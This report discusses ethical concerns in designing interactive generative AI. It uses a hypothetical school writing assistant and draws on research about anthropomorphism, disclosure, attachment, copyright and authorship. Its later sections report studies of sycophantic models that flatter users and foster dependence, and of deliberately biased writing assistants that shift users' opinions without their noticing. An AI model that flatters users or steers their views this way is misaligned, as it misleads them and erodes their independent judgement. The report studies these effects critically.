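# Anticipating ethical concerns in interactive generative AI systems during design

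## What interactive generative systems are and why ethics enters at the design stage

An interactive generative system is an AI system that produces new content and holds a two-way exchange with its user about that content. Examples include a chatbot that drafts a cover letter and then rewrites the second paragraph on request, a design program that proposes a chair and then another when the designer objects, and a companion chatbot, whose product is largely the conversation itself. Most have a conversational user interface, which people operate in typed or spoken language. Researchers use the term co-creative AI for systems whose contributions blend with the user's in one shared product, such as a story or a drawing.

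Designers make decisions about these systems before anyone knows how the public will use them. Efforts to foresee ethical problems at that stage draw on research into human-computer interaction and on an older body of work about governing new technologies, much of it written with nuclear power or nanotechnology in mind.

### Classifiers, image generators and scripted chatbots

A classifier, such as a spam filter, sorts inputs into predefined categories, so a tester who has the correct labels can count its mistakes. Co-creative AI also categorises and interprets data, but it creates data as well (Rezwana and Maher, 2022, *Identifying Ethical Issues in AI Partners in Human-AI Co-Creation*). When it drafts a paragraph, there is usually no correct version to compare it with. Even an accurate paragraph may be the wrong thing to provide, for instance because the person asking was supposed to write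 it.

A one-shot image generator creates images without conversing with the user. Lin and Riedl (2023), in *An Ontology of Co-Creative AI Systems*, compare it to a subcontractor. The user writes a specification (the prompt), the system fills the canvas to match, and the user has no say in individual decisions until the picture is finished. The other roles they describe need more exchange between user and system. A critic comments on the work without altering it, a teammate helps alter it, and a coach helps the user get better at the skill without altering the work.

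A scripted chatbot converses within limits that its designers set in advance. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes older dialogue systems as matching what a person said against a library of plans, so an unclear request was a problem only until the system found the match. Current systems accept requests that fit no predefined plan, often from people who have not yet settled what they want. This makes it harder to check for potential harm before release. A team can read every line of a scripted chatbot but not every reply that a generative system might compose, so it has to judge the generative system from samples and from what it can imagine people asking.

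The boundaries are unclear, and Lin and Riedl acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of co-creative AI. In *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity*, Singh, Hindriks and colleagues (2025) use a strict definition that requires two-way interaction and mutual adaptation, and they classify the image generator Dall-E as only a support tool. They also exclude academic writing because its goals do not change as the work proceeds. Their review would therefore leave out an essay helper, even though it is an interactive generative system.

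A single product can also span several categories. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* classifies 49% of consumer messages as "asking", where the user wants information or advice, and 40% as "doing", where the user wants a draft, a plan or some code. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, writing makes up 40% of work-related messages, and about two-thirds of those involve existing text. Users can therefore get advice, editing and ghostwriting in the same chat window, and nothing on the screen marks the change from one to another.

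### From one button to conversation

Until recently, most co-creative tools gave the user and the AI few ways to converse. Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Designing Creative AI Partners with COFI*, coded the interaction design of 92 co-creative systems from 1996 to 2021. In 82.6% of them, the AI could communicate with the user only through the shared product, and in only 4.3% did it use text. Users communicated with the AI through buttons or sliders in roughly seven systems out of ten, and in 21.7% they had no way to address it deliberately. Collabdraw, a sketching program from 2019, had a single button, which submitted the user's strokes and ended the turn. The music system EDME let the user pick an emotion and played something to match, but gave the user no way to tell it they disliked the result. These percentages reflect the whole period better than they reflect 2021, since 73 of the 92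 systems came from an archive that stops in 2017.

Part of the explanation is that, as Rezwana and Maher found, the field focused on what the AI could make and much less on how people would work with it. The rest is probably technical. A drawing program that could discuss the drawing would have needed a second system for language, and such systems were then very limited. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it, removed that obstacle. According to *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), interaction in natural language distinguishes them from earlier creativity support tools. By 2023, Lin and Riedl were calling text prompts the popular paradigm. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) describe AI moving from static tool to active partner.

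Rezwana and Maher recommended two-way communication between user and AI as an improvement, and it is now standard. It brought problems that a single button could hardly cause. In their own trial with 38 people, participants thought an AI that talked to them was more reliable than one that didn't, although the two had the same abilities.

### A writing assistant for school students

This report uses an imaginary writing assistant for school students as a running example. It drafts text on request, comments on what the student has written, remembers past sessions, and chats about whatever the student brings up. These are all ordinary features.

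In Lin and Riedl's terms, the assistant is a subcontractor and a critic, and its makers probably want it to be a coach too. These roles conflict when a student with an essay due in the morning wants a subcontractor but the teacher recommended the assistant as a coach. The assistant's memory complicates things further. Ram and colleagues distinguish systems that drop a request after one turn from those that let it fade and those that keep it until someone revises or revokes it. If the assistant is the last kind, a single instruction in September to keep sentences short still shapes the student's essays the following May, and a remark about the parents' divorce might too.

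The student is a direct stakeholder, someone who uses the system. The teacher who marks the essays, the classmates graded alongside the student and the parents mentioned in the chat are indirect stakeholders, because the assistant affects them although they never use it. In *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, Brey (2012) calls much the same group non-user stakeholders, such as people who live near a power plant.

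*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali) divides stakeholders differently. Active stakeholders build, deploy or operate a system, while passive ones bear its effects without contributing to its development or operation. The paper counts end users as active, which is a poor fit for a fifteen-year-old whose school bought the assistant without asking the students. A designer needs to know who uses a system and, separately, who has influence over it.

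### What each stage of design still allows

The company would take the assistant through five stages, though real teams loop back and skip.

| Stage | What the team has | What it can still change cheaply | What has become costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | A written description, some sketches | Whether the assistant drafts text at all, whom it serves, whether it has a memory | Almost nothing |
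| Prototype | A rough version on top of an existing language model | Tone, persona, what the memory keeps | Switching models, once other parts depend on one |
| Testing | A nearly complete product and its first users | Instructions to the model, warnings, default settings | Dropping a main function |
| Release | A product in classrooms | Wording and settings that the company controls centrally | Promises to schools, data that students have already entered |
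| Revision | Usage records and complaints | The same wording and settings | Habits, lesson plans, a year of stored conversations |

Rezwana and Maher want designers to address ethical issues at every step, but Tantalaki and colleagues observe that the room for fundamental change shrinks as development commits resources. Designers can remove the drafting function at the concept stage by deleting a line from a document, but by the middle of a school term, students rely on it and teachers have planned around it.

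### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described the general form of this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People can control a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet know enough about its harmful social effects to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the book on what happens later: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge used the term entrenchment for the process in between, in which a technology becomes established and hard to change.

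Collingridge's cases were large: nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Long lead times and heavy capital made their mistakes expensive. With software, the company can change the assistant's wording and settings overnight for every school at once. This weakens the second horn of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is hard to change once it is widely used. But anything that has become part of people's lives is much harder to change. An update cannot take back the secrets a student has confided over a year, or replace the writing practice the student skipped.

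Genus and Stirling complain that authors who cite Collingridge's dilemma rarely engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge recommended keeping options open and preferring "corrigible" decisions, whose errors people can find and correct, and he did not rely mainly on better foresight. He also recommended keeping the "control cost" low, which is the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision.

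For example, the team could store each item the assistant remembers as a separate line that the student can read and delete. Or it could keep retraining a personal model on everything the student writes, which might capture the student's style better. If the memory turns out to be a mistake, the stored lines can simply be deleted, while the retrained models may have to be discarded. The team can prefer the first design for this reason without knowing which harm, if any, will occur.

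Anticipation is still needed alongside corrigibility, for two reasons. Corrigibility helps only after somebody notices an error, and by then the error has usually harmed someone. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to determine in advance who counts as affected, or how those people should gain influence.

### Exploring plausible effects

Brey's method, anticipatory technology ethics, also starts from our ignorance of how a technology will develop. Speculation about future technology is often very wrong, so an ethicist may end up studying the wrong issues. One cautious response is to consider only what nearly any version of the technology will involve, such as radioactive waste in the case of nuclear energy. Brey prefers to forecast products and uses as well, because this reveals many more issues, even though the forecasts will sometimes be wrong.

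The method works on three levels. At the technology level, the analyst examines the techniques themselves, relying mainly on engineers for information. The artifact level concerns the kinds of product people build from those techniques, and the application level concerns particular uses, users and settings. For both, the analyst uses existing forecasts, expert surveys and round tables. The analyst then checks the resulting descriptions against moral values and principles to identify issues, and evaluates those issues afterwards.

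At the technology level, one concern about the writing assistant is that language models produce fluent text whether or not it is true. At the artifact level, an assistant with a memory accumulates a record of a minor's thoughts. At the application level, a student might use the same assistant during a graded exam, for homework practice, or alone in their bedroom at midnight when they are lonely. Sorting concerns by level is useful partly because it shows who can act on them. The company may be able to do little about the model's tendency to produce fluent but false text. However, it chose to give the assistant a memory, and it shares responsibility with schools and families for how students use it.

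A known weakness of such forecasts is that people carry past and present conditions into the futures they imagine, as constraints. Jääskeläinen, Sanchez and Holzapfel (2025) observed this in *Anticipatory Technology Ethics Reflection by Eliciting Creative AI Imaginaries*, where they applied Brey's levels to two workshops. The participants, who work with creative AI, wrote abstracts of imaginary future research. This is a form of design fiction, which uses invented technologies to draw out reactions.

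Anticipatory governance is a broader idea and requires less certainty. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'*, the political scientist David Guston (2014) defines it as a capacity, spread through society, to manage emerging technologies "while such management is still possible". He develops the idea through the early history of the US National Nanotechnology Initiative. It has three parts: foresight, public engagement, and integration, which brings social and ethical reflection into technical work. One objection was that the public knew almost nothing about nanotechnology and so had little to contribute. This objection is weaker for chatbots, which many students and teachers already use.

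The two approaches differ over prediction. Brey's ideal result is a systematic prediction, with dates, of future products and uses. OECD's *Anticipatory innovation*, which follows Guston here, holds that anticipation means asking questions about plausible futures in order to act in the present. The second aim seems more workable for a design team. The team cannot determine from a concept document whether students will confide in the assistant, but it can agree that some might and decide what the assistant should do when one of them writes that she has stopped eating. However, almost anything is plausible, so the list of possible effects can grow without end, and the team needs more than plausibility to decide where to spend its money. Brey's insistence on testing imagined products for feasibility helps limit the list.

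Such an exercise produces a list of concerns. A concern is a possible wrong or harm that someone foresees, and it becomes a harm only if it happens. For example, the possibility that students will stop learning to build an argument is a concern at the concept meeting and becomes a harm once a student has failed to learn it. If the harm never happens, the concern may have been groundless or the team may have acted on it in time, and the absence of harm does not show which. The two terms are easily confused in the literature. Tantalaki and colleagues, for instance, gathered judgements from people and a language model about which harms could follow from biased systems in hiring and medical diagnosis. Those judgements are concerns, however many respondents agreed on them.

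## How conversation changes trust, disclosure and attachment

A conversational system gives users impressions of itself that have little to do with how well it works. It answers in full sentences, responds to what the user typed, and perhaps apologises. People infer from these cues that it is competent or has something like a mind. Those inferences can change how much they rely on it, what they tell it and whether they come back. The team behind the writing assistant could produce these effects by rewording the assistant's messages, without improving its essays.

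### From cues to inferences

Suppose a student types that she is dreading an essay, and the assistant replies, "That sounds stressful. I find openings hard too." The reply invites anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feeling or intention to a system. She might conclude that the assistant understands essays, or that it sympathises with her. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) separates attributions of intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, from attributions of experience, such as emotion and consciousness. The review *The Embodied Hijack* reports that, in their experiment, the mental states people attributed to a model predicted their trust in its advice differently from judgements of its intelligence alone. A design team therefore cannot assume that making the assistant warmer will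 lead students to trust its comments on their argument more.

A survey described in *AI models as consciousness attributors* found that signs of self-reflection and emotion did more than apparent knowledge to make a chatbot seem conscious. The same cue made the chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less conscious to others, so no single tone will strike every student the same way.

People ascribe beliefs and goals even to systems that they acknowledge have none, as *The Embodied Hijack* reports from an earlier review, and they do so most reliably when the system produces language and responds to what they typed. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that a significant number of other users sincerely attribute mental states to AI. A notice that the assistant is a program could correct a sincere mistake, but it can do less about the reactions of people who already know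 that the system has no beliefs or goals.

### Computers as social actors

Researchers noticed such reactions long before chatbots were fluent. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people apply to computers the social rules they follow with each other, an idea known as "computers are social actors".

Their best-known experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party asks. In the experiment, a computer taught each participant facts about American culture, tested them, and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. Those who answered on the same computer gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those in the other room. The computer had no face or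 voice and never referred to itself as "I", and the participants used computers every day. In related studies summarised in *Talking body*, people rated a computer more highly when the researchers labelled it a teammate, and preferred computers that flattered them.

Nass and Byron Reeves explained this by evolution. For most of human history only living things behaved socially, so people respond to social cues automatically, and experience with computers should make no difference. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) tested that prediction by repeating the politeness experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

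Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to technology only while it is new. That may be right, but the original comparison had just ten people in each group, so the effect may never have been as large as it looked. Heyselaar also notes that people today might assume the two computers are connected and be polite to both.

Researchers disagree about what this means for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that the idea will hold, since chatbots are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer did. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* raises the possibility that people gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. A fifteen-year-old who has used chatbots for years might skip the greeting and still confide in one. The theory gives the team a reason to look for social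 responses, but it will have to find out which ones its own users have, and check again as they get used to the product.

### What generative AI invites users to feel

Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, gives a philosophical account that does not depend on what users believe. It uses the concept of an affordance, a response that an object makes natural for a particular kind of user, as a chair makes sitting natural for people with human bodies and customs. Generative models imitate human expression, and people tend to treat coherent, responsive behaviour as intentional, at least while the exchange lasts. Generative AI therefore affords what Klenk calls "experience-as-real", which means that it makes it natural for users to take its output as something that somebody meant. A chat window, a memory and a voice all strengthen this effect.

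Klenk argues that the ethical questions begin with this experience, so designers need not first decide whether machines have minds. Users who know that a system understands nothing may still defer to its "judgements" and check its work less carefully. This is one cause of over-reliance, which means relying on a system more than its quality warrants. The same affordance can also do good. Klenk suggests that a system could help users think by laying out the assumptions behind its output.

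The argument explains why reliance, disclosure and attachment tend to come up together, and why an "AI" label may not prevent any of them. Experiments are needed to establish how strong the invitation is and how many people decline it.

### Two sketching partners of equal ability

Rezwana and Maher (2022) detail their 38-person trial in *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement*. They built two versions of Creative PenPal, a program that shows sketches to inspire someone drawing a design. In the silent version, users pressed buttons to see a typical example of the object, something that looked like their drawing, or something related in theme. For a gamer's chair, these might be an ordinary gaming chair, a wheelchair and a pair of headphones.

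The talking version offered the same kinds of sketches and added a cartoon pencil. The pencil introduced itself and, after each sketch, asked whether the user liked it. It used text and a recorded human voice with a robotic filter. If the user clicked "No", the pencil looked sad, apologised and promised not to show that sketch again.

Neither version contained a working AI. The study used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden person performs part of what the system appears to do. This person watched the user's canvas and chose similar-looking sketches from a folder of 25, while the program picked the typical and related sketches at random. All 38 participants used both versions, half starting with each, and all believed they were dealing with an AI.

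| Survey measure | Talking version | Silent version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support for creativity (out of 100) | 80.9 | 73.1 | 0.021 |
| Collaboration (out of 20) | 14.7 | 11.4 | 0.002 |
| Good communication with the AI (out of 10) | 8.3 | 6.3 | below 0.001 |
| More like a partner than a tool (out of 10) | 6.4 | 5.0 | 0.023 |

In Rezwana and Maher's interviews, 30 participants described the talking version of the program as more like a partner than the silent version. Many found it more intelligent, helpful and reliable, and 27 were satisfied with the design they had made with it. Six compared the silent version, unprompted, to a Google image search. One participant thought the talking version changed its pictures in response to feedback. Rezwana and Maher don't describe it doing so, apart from its promise not to repeat a rejected sketch, so it seems that asking for feedback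 was enough to suggest that the program was learning.

The difference in collaboration scores is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. Rezwana and Maher had rewritten the two statements behind the score, and one was now about good and meaningful communication with the AI. Only one version of the AI communicated, so it was almost certain to score higher on that statement. The "partner" statement is a fairer test, and its result is weaker. None of the survey's other five factors, which included immersion and enjoyment, differed significantly. Rezwana and Maher therefore report in a companion paper that the survey found no significant difference in engagement, although interviewees described themselves as more engaged.

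The cause of the differences is also unclear. The talking version added speech, an avatar, apologies and requests for feedback all at once, so any of them might have produced the effect. Participants also designed a chair for gamers with the silent version and a shopping cart for elderly people with the talking one, though pilot studies had found no significant influence of the task. The same hidden person chose sketches in every session and could presumably tell which version was running.

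For a team worried about over-reliance, the larger gap is that the experiment did not measure whether participants relied on the system. They called the talking version reliable, but none of them had to decide whether to follow bad advice. Rezwana and Maher also ask whether the effect would persist if users learned that both versions had the same ability, which their participants did not know.

Eleven people preferred the silent version, nine of them because pressing buttons was faster. But one participant paid more attention with the talking version because someone seemed to be talking, and thought this made the design better.

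### Human-like behaviour over many turns

Creative PenPal repeated a few fixed lines, whereas a language model's fifth reply may be unlike its first. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called AnthroBench to measure this. A language model played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four systems from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other models then checked the replies for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming to have a body.

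All four systems used first-person pronouns and validated the user in more than half of their messages. Human-like behaviour was most frequent in conversations about friendship and life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn.

That last figure is a good reason to test more than one turn, but it does not show that the behaviour builds up. Four of the five turns come after the first, so a rare behaviour that was equally likely in every turn would first appear in one of those four about 80% of the time. The finding that a human-like reply was more likely to be followed by another, especially when it involved a claim about inner states or a body, is better evidence of build-up. This could partly reflect the topic, though, since a conversation about loneliness may invite such replies throughout.

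To check whether these behaviours affect real people, the researchers also had 1,101 participants talk for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro instructed to show either many human-like behaviours or few. On a five-point scale of human-likeness, participants rated the first version 4 on average and the second 3.25. This supports the first step of the mechanism, from cue to inference, more firmly than the sketching experiment does. The researchers did not study what people then do with the inference.

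Designers who checked only the writing assistant's first reply to "help me with my introduction" would learn little about how it talks to a user after twenty turns about their parents' divorce.

### Agreement and users' judgement

In conversation, a system can also take the user's side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the poster in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The GPT-4o version tested was older than the April 2025 update that users criticised for flattery.

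In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. The model either endorsed the participant's behaviour or disapproved of it. On seven-point scales, participants who received endorsement felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends than those who received disapproval. They also trusted the model more, rated its answers as better and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

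The first experiment had no neutral comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in the preprint that they instructed the disapproving version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some of the gap between the two versions may come from the disapproval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other, but the effect of flattery alone is probably smaller than the first experiment suggests.

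In two further experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply. A warm, human-like tone did not change how far the reply swayed their judgement. Neither did labelling the reply as written by a person or an AI, although participants trusted the supposed AI less. People can evidently be swayed by a source they distrust. Conversation therefore influences users through more than human-like cues, and giving an assistant a colder persona does not address sycophancy. Users' perceptions of the adviser still matter, because the effect was stronger among participants who thought it was objective. Users often described sycophantic models as "fair" or "honest".

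Similarly, if the assistant praises the argument in the student's weak essay, she may take the praise for an impartial assessment and hand the essay in unchanged. This example is an extrapolation, because the experiments studied adults and concerned personal conflicts.

### Telling the system private things

People may tell a patient, sympathetic system more than they would type into a form. Klenk distinguishes two problems with this. The practical problem is that the information may have consequences the user didn't foresee, particularly when it is unclear how long the company keeps it or how else the company uses it. The second concerns autonomy, since a design that encourages the openness appropriate between friends can lead users to reveal personal information without having decided to. Rezwana and Maher add that users may not realise how much they have shared over a conversation, or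 what someone could infer from it.

There is less experimental evidence than the level of concern suggests. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an experiment in which Komura and Nomura compared two dialogue styles. The style changed how socially present the chatbot seemed and some features of the language people used to disclose things about themselves, but the other measures did not differ. A chatbot's phrasing can therefore change how people talk about themselves, but these results are not enough to conclude that people reveal more secrets to a friendlier chatbot.

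Some people have good reasons to confide in a machine. Klenk calls the freedom to say something aloud without facing another person's judgement "expressive privacy", and it matters most where there is stigma. According to surveys cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, 12% of US teenagers turn to chatbots for personal support, and many young people find it easier to discuss mental health with a chatbot than with a doctor. Refusing all personal conversation would protect users' data, but it would also prevent a student who cannot yet tell anyone that she has stopped eating from typing it to a chatbot, which she might manage to do.

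The benefit depends on what happens to the student's words afterwards. A personal essay assignment calls for private material, which the assistant keeps in its memory. Once it has stored enough, the assistant can seem to know her well even if she discloses little more.

### Attachment and coming back

Klenk opens with a woman in a café talking to an old friend, a chatbot that supported her when she lost her job. The chatbot once became forgetful and shallow for a while, but this has since been fixed. Users have reported something like grief after software changes of this kind, a reaction Klenk calls "update blues". Their attachment is real even though the chatbot cannot return it, and a company can alter or withdraw the chatbot at any time.

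A second worry is that an always attentive system will make other people seem disappointing. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks with 1,364 US adults. Some used no chatbot, and the rest had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. At the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot, but they did not spend less time with other people.

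A fifth of a point is a small effect, and the researchers had deliberately chosen topics where the user might be acting unwisely. Still, users felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory between conversations. In an earlier three-week study, which Heyselaar cites, people's ratings of a chatbot friend for intimacy and likability instead fell with each conversation. The chatbots in the two studies date from years apart, so the novelty may take longer to wear off now, or the appeal of a chatbot that converses better may not depend on novelty.

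People do get some benefit from these conversations. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better after each session and found it more helpful, and after three weeks they were no less intellectually humble than users of the neutral one. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) counted about as many positive reactions (9.96%) as negative ones (9.46%) in online discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users valued the sycophancy as accessible emotional support, while one had become "deeply convinced" that a project would succeed. Encouragement may help a student start an essay they are afraid to begin. But Ibrahim and colleagues found none of the wider benefits that usually come from feeling understood by another person, such as a stronger connection to others.

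Their last experiment shows why a team should be careful about how it measures success. After 500 people tried all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. If the writing assistant's makers count how many students return each week, the figure will rise when the assistant makes students feel understood, whether or not their essays improve.

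## Ownership, influence and responsibility when people and AI make content together

Suppose a student writes an essay with an AI writing assistant. She chooses the topic and types an opening, and the assistant drafts three more paragraphs. She cuts one and asks for a livelier ending, and the assistant then rewrites her opening to match. The finished file does not record these steps, so her teacher cannot tell which sentences are hers, and after a week she may not remember.

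It is also hard to tell who directed the work. Zhang and colleagues separate agency, deliberately starting an action, from control, having the concrete means to carry it out. The student had agency, since she decided to argue that school should start later, but she had little control over the wording. Some systems act without being asked. NOISA, a music system that Singh and colleagues describe, monitors a performer's engagement and adds melodies when it drops. Cobbie, a sketching robot, instead draws only when the user hands over the pen, and only in the area the user has picked. A Cobbie user could probably say accurately afterwards who drew what, but a performer absorbed in playing with NOISA might not be able to tell which melodies the system added.

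### Legal authorship

Owning a joint work can mean having a legal right to it, having one's name on it, or feeling that it is one's own. A person can have any of these without the others.

US copyright protects the expression of an idea, but not the idea itself. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the U.S. Copyright Office regards a prompt as instructions that convey an idea, and says the system determines most of the expression. It compares the user to someone who commissions a sculpture. Under US case law, giving the sculptor detailed suggestions does not make the client a joint author.

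To illustrate the point, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, and added a long list of photographic terms. The picture had the cat and the pipe but lacked the highly detailed wood specified in the prompt. It also showed a human hand holding the newspaper, which wasn't in the prompt. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time.

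In the Copyright Office's view, repeatedly revising a prompt does not make the user an author, because copyright does not reward effort and each revision is only "re-rolling" the dice. Nor does choosing the best result count as authorship. The law professor Daniel Gervais compared it to walking into a gallery in search of a painting of an elephant at sunset and finding one, which does not make the visitor its painter. Other respondents to the Office's consultation disagreed, including the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, who argued that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception should count as its author.

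Part of this dispute is about how well systems follow instructions, so the answer could change as they improve. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that prompts might one day give users enough control, but adds that progress could also reduce that control, because some systems rewrite the user's prompt before acting on it.

The Office's principles would give the student roughly these rights:

| What the student does | What she could claim |
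|---|---|
| Asks for ideas or an outline, then writes the essay herself | The whole essay |
| Types a detailed prompt and keeps the draft as it is | Nothing in the draft, though a creative enough prompt might have its own copyright |
| Enters her own first-person story and asks for a third-person version | Her own expression, as far as readers can still perceive it |
| Rewrites the assistant's paragraphs and adds others | Her changes and additions, if they are creative enough |
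| Arranges many generated passages into a collection | The selection and arrangement, but not the passages |

The Office has handled real cases the same way. The artist Kris Kashtanova entered a hand-drawn mask with roses into an image generator, which turned it into a realistic portrait. The Office registered only the human drawing that remained visible in the result. For a comic book with Midjourney images, it protected the text and the arrangement of the pages, but not the images.

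The design of a tool can therefore affect its users' legal position. The Office notes that editing tools, such as those that let a user select and regenerate one region of a picture, can give control over individual elements that prompts alone do not. Whether the result qualifies for copyright still depends on the case. Applicants must also disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and describe what the human contributed, which is difficult if nobody kept a record.

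The assistant cannot be a joint author. US law defines a joint work as one whose authors intend to merge their contributions, and the US Copyright Office says an AI system cannot form that intention. A draft the assistant wrote alone therefore has no copyright owner.

Courts have so far settled only the extreme case, in which AI is said to have made a work alone. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, sought copyright for an image that he said his AI system, DABUS, had created independently. A US appeals court rejected the claim in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026). India's Copyright Office also refused to recognise DABUS as an author, as Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author*.

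Jason Allen's case is closer to ordinary use. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that Allen used more than 600 prompts to refine a Midjourney image that won first place at the Colorado State Fair. Allen compares the software to a camera and relies on an 1884 Supreme Court decision that protected a photograph. The photographer in that case had posed the sitter and arranged the costume and draperies, so the comparison depends on whether Allen's prompts gave him similar control over the image. The case was still before a federal court in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

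Other countries also require a human author but weigh the human contribution differently. Japan's guidelines, which the U.S. Copyright Office summarises, list the number of attempts and the user's choice among outputs as relevant factors.

### Credit and the feeling of ownership

Authorship matters a great deal for homework, though copyright rarely does because students do not sell their essays. People do not always name the author they feel should be named.

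*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2024) studied people's sense of ownership over AI-written text in two experiments, with 30 and 96 participants. Participants generally did not feel that they owned text an AI had written for them, but they also did not publicly name the AI as an author. The more influence they had over the text, the more they felt it was theirs. Personalising the text to resemble their own style did not increase this feeling.

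The second experiment also included ghostwriters whom participants believed to be human. Participants were more willing to attribute ownership of the text to a human ghostwriter than to an AI, but they still left the ghostwriter out when declaring authorship. The gap between felt ownership and declared authorship was wider for human ghostwriters. People evidently leave out human helpers too, so a student who doesn't credit an AI may be following an old habit more than trying to hide its use.

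Control has a similar effect in other creative work. Across 62 papers on artistic co-creation, Singh and colleagues found that giving users more control increased their satisfaction, trust and sense of ownership. If this carries over to essays, a student who approves suggestions one sentence at a time will probably feel more like the author than one who accepts a whole draft. But her feeling is poor evidence of how much she contributed, because the assistant might have written every sentence she approved.

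For schools, Klenk's distinction between the value of a product and the value of producing it may be the more important one. A customer who orders a product description wants the description, but a teacher who sets an essay about school starting times wants students to practise arguing and does not need the essay itself. Even an honest note that the assistant wrote half the essay would not give the student that practice.

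### Influence on opinions

An assistant can affect what a person argues as well as how well they argue it. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* by asking 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while others saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Five hundred other people then judged the opinions in the posts.

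Participants who wrote with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as those who wrote alone. Their answers in a survey afterwards had also shifted towards the assistant's position, which suggests that they were not just accepting convenient text.

In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) followed this up with two experiments on topics including standardised testing and the death penalty, with 2,582 people in total. Attitudes again moved towards the position the suggestions favoured, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

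Some participants instead read similar arguments as ordinary text, which had a weaker effect than suggestions during writing. So the assistant did more than bring arguments to people's attention. This may be because people come to regard a position as their own once they have written in its favour, though the comparison does not establish this. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the shift. A notice under the text box that suggestions may be biased would therefore probably not help the student much.

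These experiments measured attitudes soon after a single writing task, and the researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided. A commercial assistant would probably favor one side less consistently, but students might use it every week for years, and any slant it had would reach all of them.

Nobody would need to intend that lean. Klenk points out that concepts such as manipulation normally involve a person with an aim, whereas a generative system can mislead people without anyone planning it. Even with good intentions, the company could be manipulating students if, for instance, it had the assistant steer essays towards healthy eating in a way that bypassed their reasoning. Klenk adds that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose some of their ability to judge independently.

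### Writing that becomes more alike

Suggestions can also reduce the variety of what a group of people writes. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2024) had 38 writers produce argumentative essays with GPT-3, with InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback), or without a model. Essays by different people were more similar when written with InstructGPT than without a model, but GPT-3 did not have this effect.

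The added similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT supplied, while the sentences people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before. Writers who reject the suggestions may therefore lose little variety. The result also suggests that training a model to give answers people prefer can narrow what it offers. Both models are now old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current assistants.

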